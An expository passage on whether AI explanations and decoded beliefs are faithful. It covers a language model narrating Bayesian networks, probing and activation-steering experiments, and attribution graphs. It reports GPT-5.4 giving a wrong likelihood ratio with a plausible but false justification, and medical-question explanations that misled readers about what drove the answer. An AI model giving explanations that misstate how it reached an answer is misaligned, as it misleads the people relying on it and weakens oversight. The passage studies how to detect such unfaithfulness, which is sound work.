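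One network models a case in which investigators have matched traces found on the suspect to the victim, and then match traces found on the victim to the suspect. Because the first match suggests contact between them, the second has a likelihood ratio of about 18. Keppens gave the complete network to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it 100 times to calculate and explain this figure. In nearly half of the runs, the model answered about 390, which would be correct only if investigators had not found the first match. If the odds of guilt before the second match were 1 to 100, a ratio of 18 would raise the probability of guilt to 15 percent, and a ratio of 390 would raise it to 80 percent.

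The explanations made the error harder to notice. A typical one included the claim that the first match makes no difference once one knows whether the suspect is guilty. This is false in that network, but it sounds like the independence that Bayesian networks often contain. In another network, about a juror who learns of a defendant's earlier offences after an acquittal, four of 100 runs treated evidence for innocence as evidence for guilt.

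When Keppens supplied the exact probabilities and the likelihood ratio and told the language model not to recalculate them, all the reported ratios were correct. This is a sensible way to build such a tool, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness because the model only had to copy the number. The reasons it gave could still be poor. In the juror's case, the text at first did little more than restate the probabilities. Once Keppens also supplied the numbers that an inference algorithm passes between nodes, the text often described the explaining away that produced the result. The program's intermediate steps thus helped to explain the relations, which is some reason not to treat the steps and the relations separately. Keppens judged the explanations from selected examples, so the study doesn't measure how often the reasons were right. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but readers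 would still need a way to check the explanations.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, define faithfulness by comparing the concepts that a language model's explanation implies were influential with those that really were. To find which concepts really were influential, they have another language model rewrite the question with one concept changed, then check whether the answer changes. They estimate the size of each concept's effect with a Bayesian hierarchical model. On medical questions, they found explanations that misled readers about which evidence had influenced the answer.

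The same test is easier with a Bayesian network because the software can make the change and recalculate exactly. Deleting the first match raises the ratio from 18 to 390, which supports the narrator's explanation if it says the first match reduces the value of the second, and disproves it if it says the first match makes no difference. Software could check every such sentence before anyone reads it.

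### Beliefs a network has and beliefs it uses

Someone who inspects a neural network directly has a probe that decodes a belief from its activations, but no second model of the whole network to compare with the original. The decoded belief may be accurate without contributing to the output.

Tsvilodub and colleagues faced this problem with the language models that recommended flights. Probes had decoded beliefs from both models that received extra training, one on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on users' real preferences. But in conversations where the decoded belief was more accurate, the recommendations were no closer to the ideal assistant's. The researchers conclude that probes alone can't show whether the belief is causally involved at all.

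They therefore changed the beliefs. To plant the belief that a user prefers cheap flights, say, they took 500 conversations in which the ideal assistant held this belief most strongly, and averaged the model's activations. Then they mixed the average into a new conversation:

new activations = ½ × old activations + ½ × average

They edited 33 consecutive tokens across eight layers, because editing a single token in a single layer had no effect. Given the same new belief, the ideal assistant would change its recommendation in about a third of the conversations, and the model should do so in only those conversations. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of conversation equal weight, so a model that ignored the edit would score about 0.5.

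| Measure | Trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations | Trained on users' real preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement when an exact formula uses the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy after planting a belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Balanced accuracy after planting the other model's version of the belief | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The first model used its beliefs to some extent, while the second seems hardly to have used them. When the researchers put the second model's decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula, the recommendations were better than the model's own, so the model had useful information that it didn't fully act on. A display of its beliefs would have been fairly accurate but would have explained little about its recommendations.

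It also matters which layer the display reads from. In the first model's upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but replacing it with a different one no longer affected the recommendation, presumably because the model had already used the belief by that point. A display connected to one of those layers would show plausible probabilities that had no influence on the answer.

Random edits of the same size barely changed the recommendations, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. But the researchers may have planted more than the belief, because an average over 500 conversations contains everything those conversations have in common. Editing only the part of the activations that the probe reads would be a stricter test. The researchers also chose the layers and tokens to suit the first model, so the second may use its beliefs at other layers or tokens.

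A Bayesian observer can update after every round or take in all the evidence at once, and both methods give the same posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the connections between tokens so that the model could use only one of these methods. Its agreement with the ideal assistant dropped from 0.84 to 0.68 when it had to process the evidence all at once, and to 0.56 when it had to go round by round. Without these restrictions, the model seems to work more in the all-at-once way, though neither method alone describes it well. A display that showed a prior turning into a posterior after each round could therefore have the right numbers but misrepresent how the model got them.

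### When the edit itself is at fault

An intervention on a belief can fail because the edit was a bad one, so a failure doesn't prove that the belief has no effect on the output. Sarfati and colleagues showed this with Llama-3.2-1B, which had estimated the average and spread of a list of numbers. They took activations from lists with an average of 300 and tried to move the model's estimate to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. The usual method is to move the activations halfway along a straight line to those for an average of 700. This shifted the average but made the spread far too large, because the line left the curve on which these activations lie. Moving along the curve instead shifted the average and kept the spread close to 100.

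An inspector who had used only the straight line might have wrongly concluded that the model can't represent an average of 500 with a spread of 100, or that average and spread can't be separated in it. Correcting a model by editing its beliefs is also risky, because an edit to one belief can damage another that nobody was checking.

However, this result is weaker evidence than Tsvilodub and colleagues' that the model uses its beliefs. In the comparison of the line and the curve, Sarfati and colleagues edited the last layer, where only a fixed calculation separates the activations from the output. A change there is almost bound to affect the answer, so the effect doesn't show that the model had relied on the same belief in its earlier layers. All the tasks were also numerical. For ordinary text, there is little evidence beyond Levinson's weak steering results.

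To test a decoded belief convincingly, an inspector would predict what the output should be if the belief had a specific new value, then change the belief to that value. The output should change as predicted, while everything unrelated stays the same. Equally large random edits should not have this effect. Removing the belief should also make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. If the model performed just as well without it, the belief was either unused or also stored elsewhere.

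### Graphs of features

In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrived at its next token. They look much like Bayesian networks, since both consist of nodes and arrows, but the parts mean different things. Most nodes are features that a substitute network learned in order to reproduce part of the original model's calculation. Nobody defined these features beforehand, and people name them by looking at texts in which they are active. The number on an arrow is the amount one feature's activity adds to another's for a single prompt, which can be negative and isn't a conditional probability.

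If a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show an arrow from a feature for Texas to one for Austin. The arrow describes only this prompt, so a question about Oakland needs a new graph, whereas a conditional probability table would cover the other values of the parent node too. The graph also has no prior for a critic to dispute and no table from which to calculate a posterior.

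Attribution graphs combine the difficulties of surrogates and probes. The substitute network may reach the same answer by a different route, so someone has to test the graph on the original model. For example, an inspector could replace the original model's activity for Texas with its activity for California and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. If it does, that is good evidence for the path through Texas. The graph could still be incomplete, because the original model may have a second route to Austin that the substitute network lacks.
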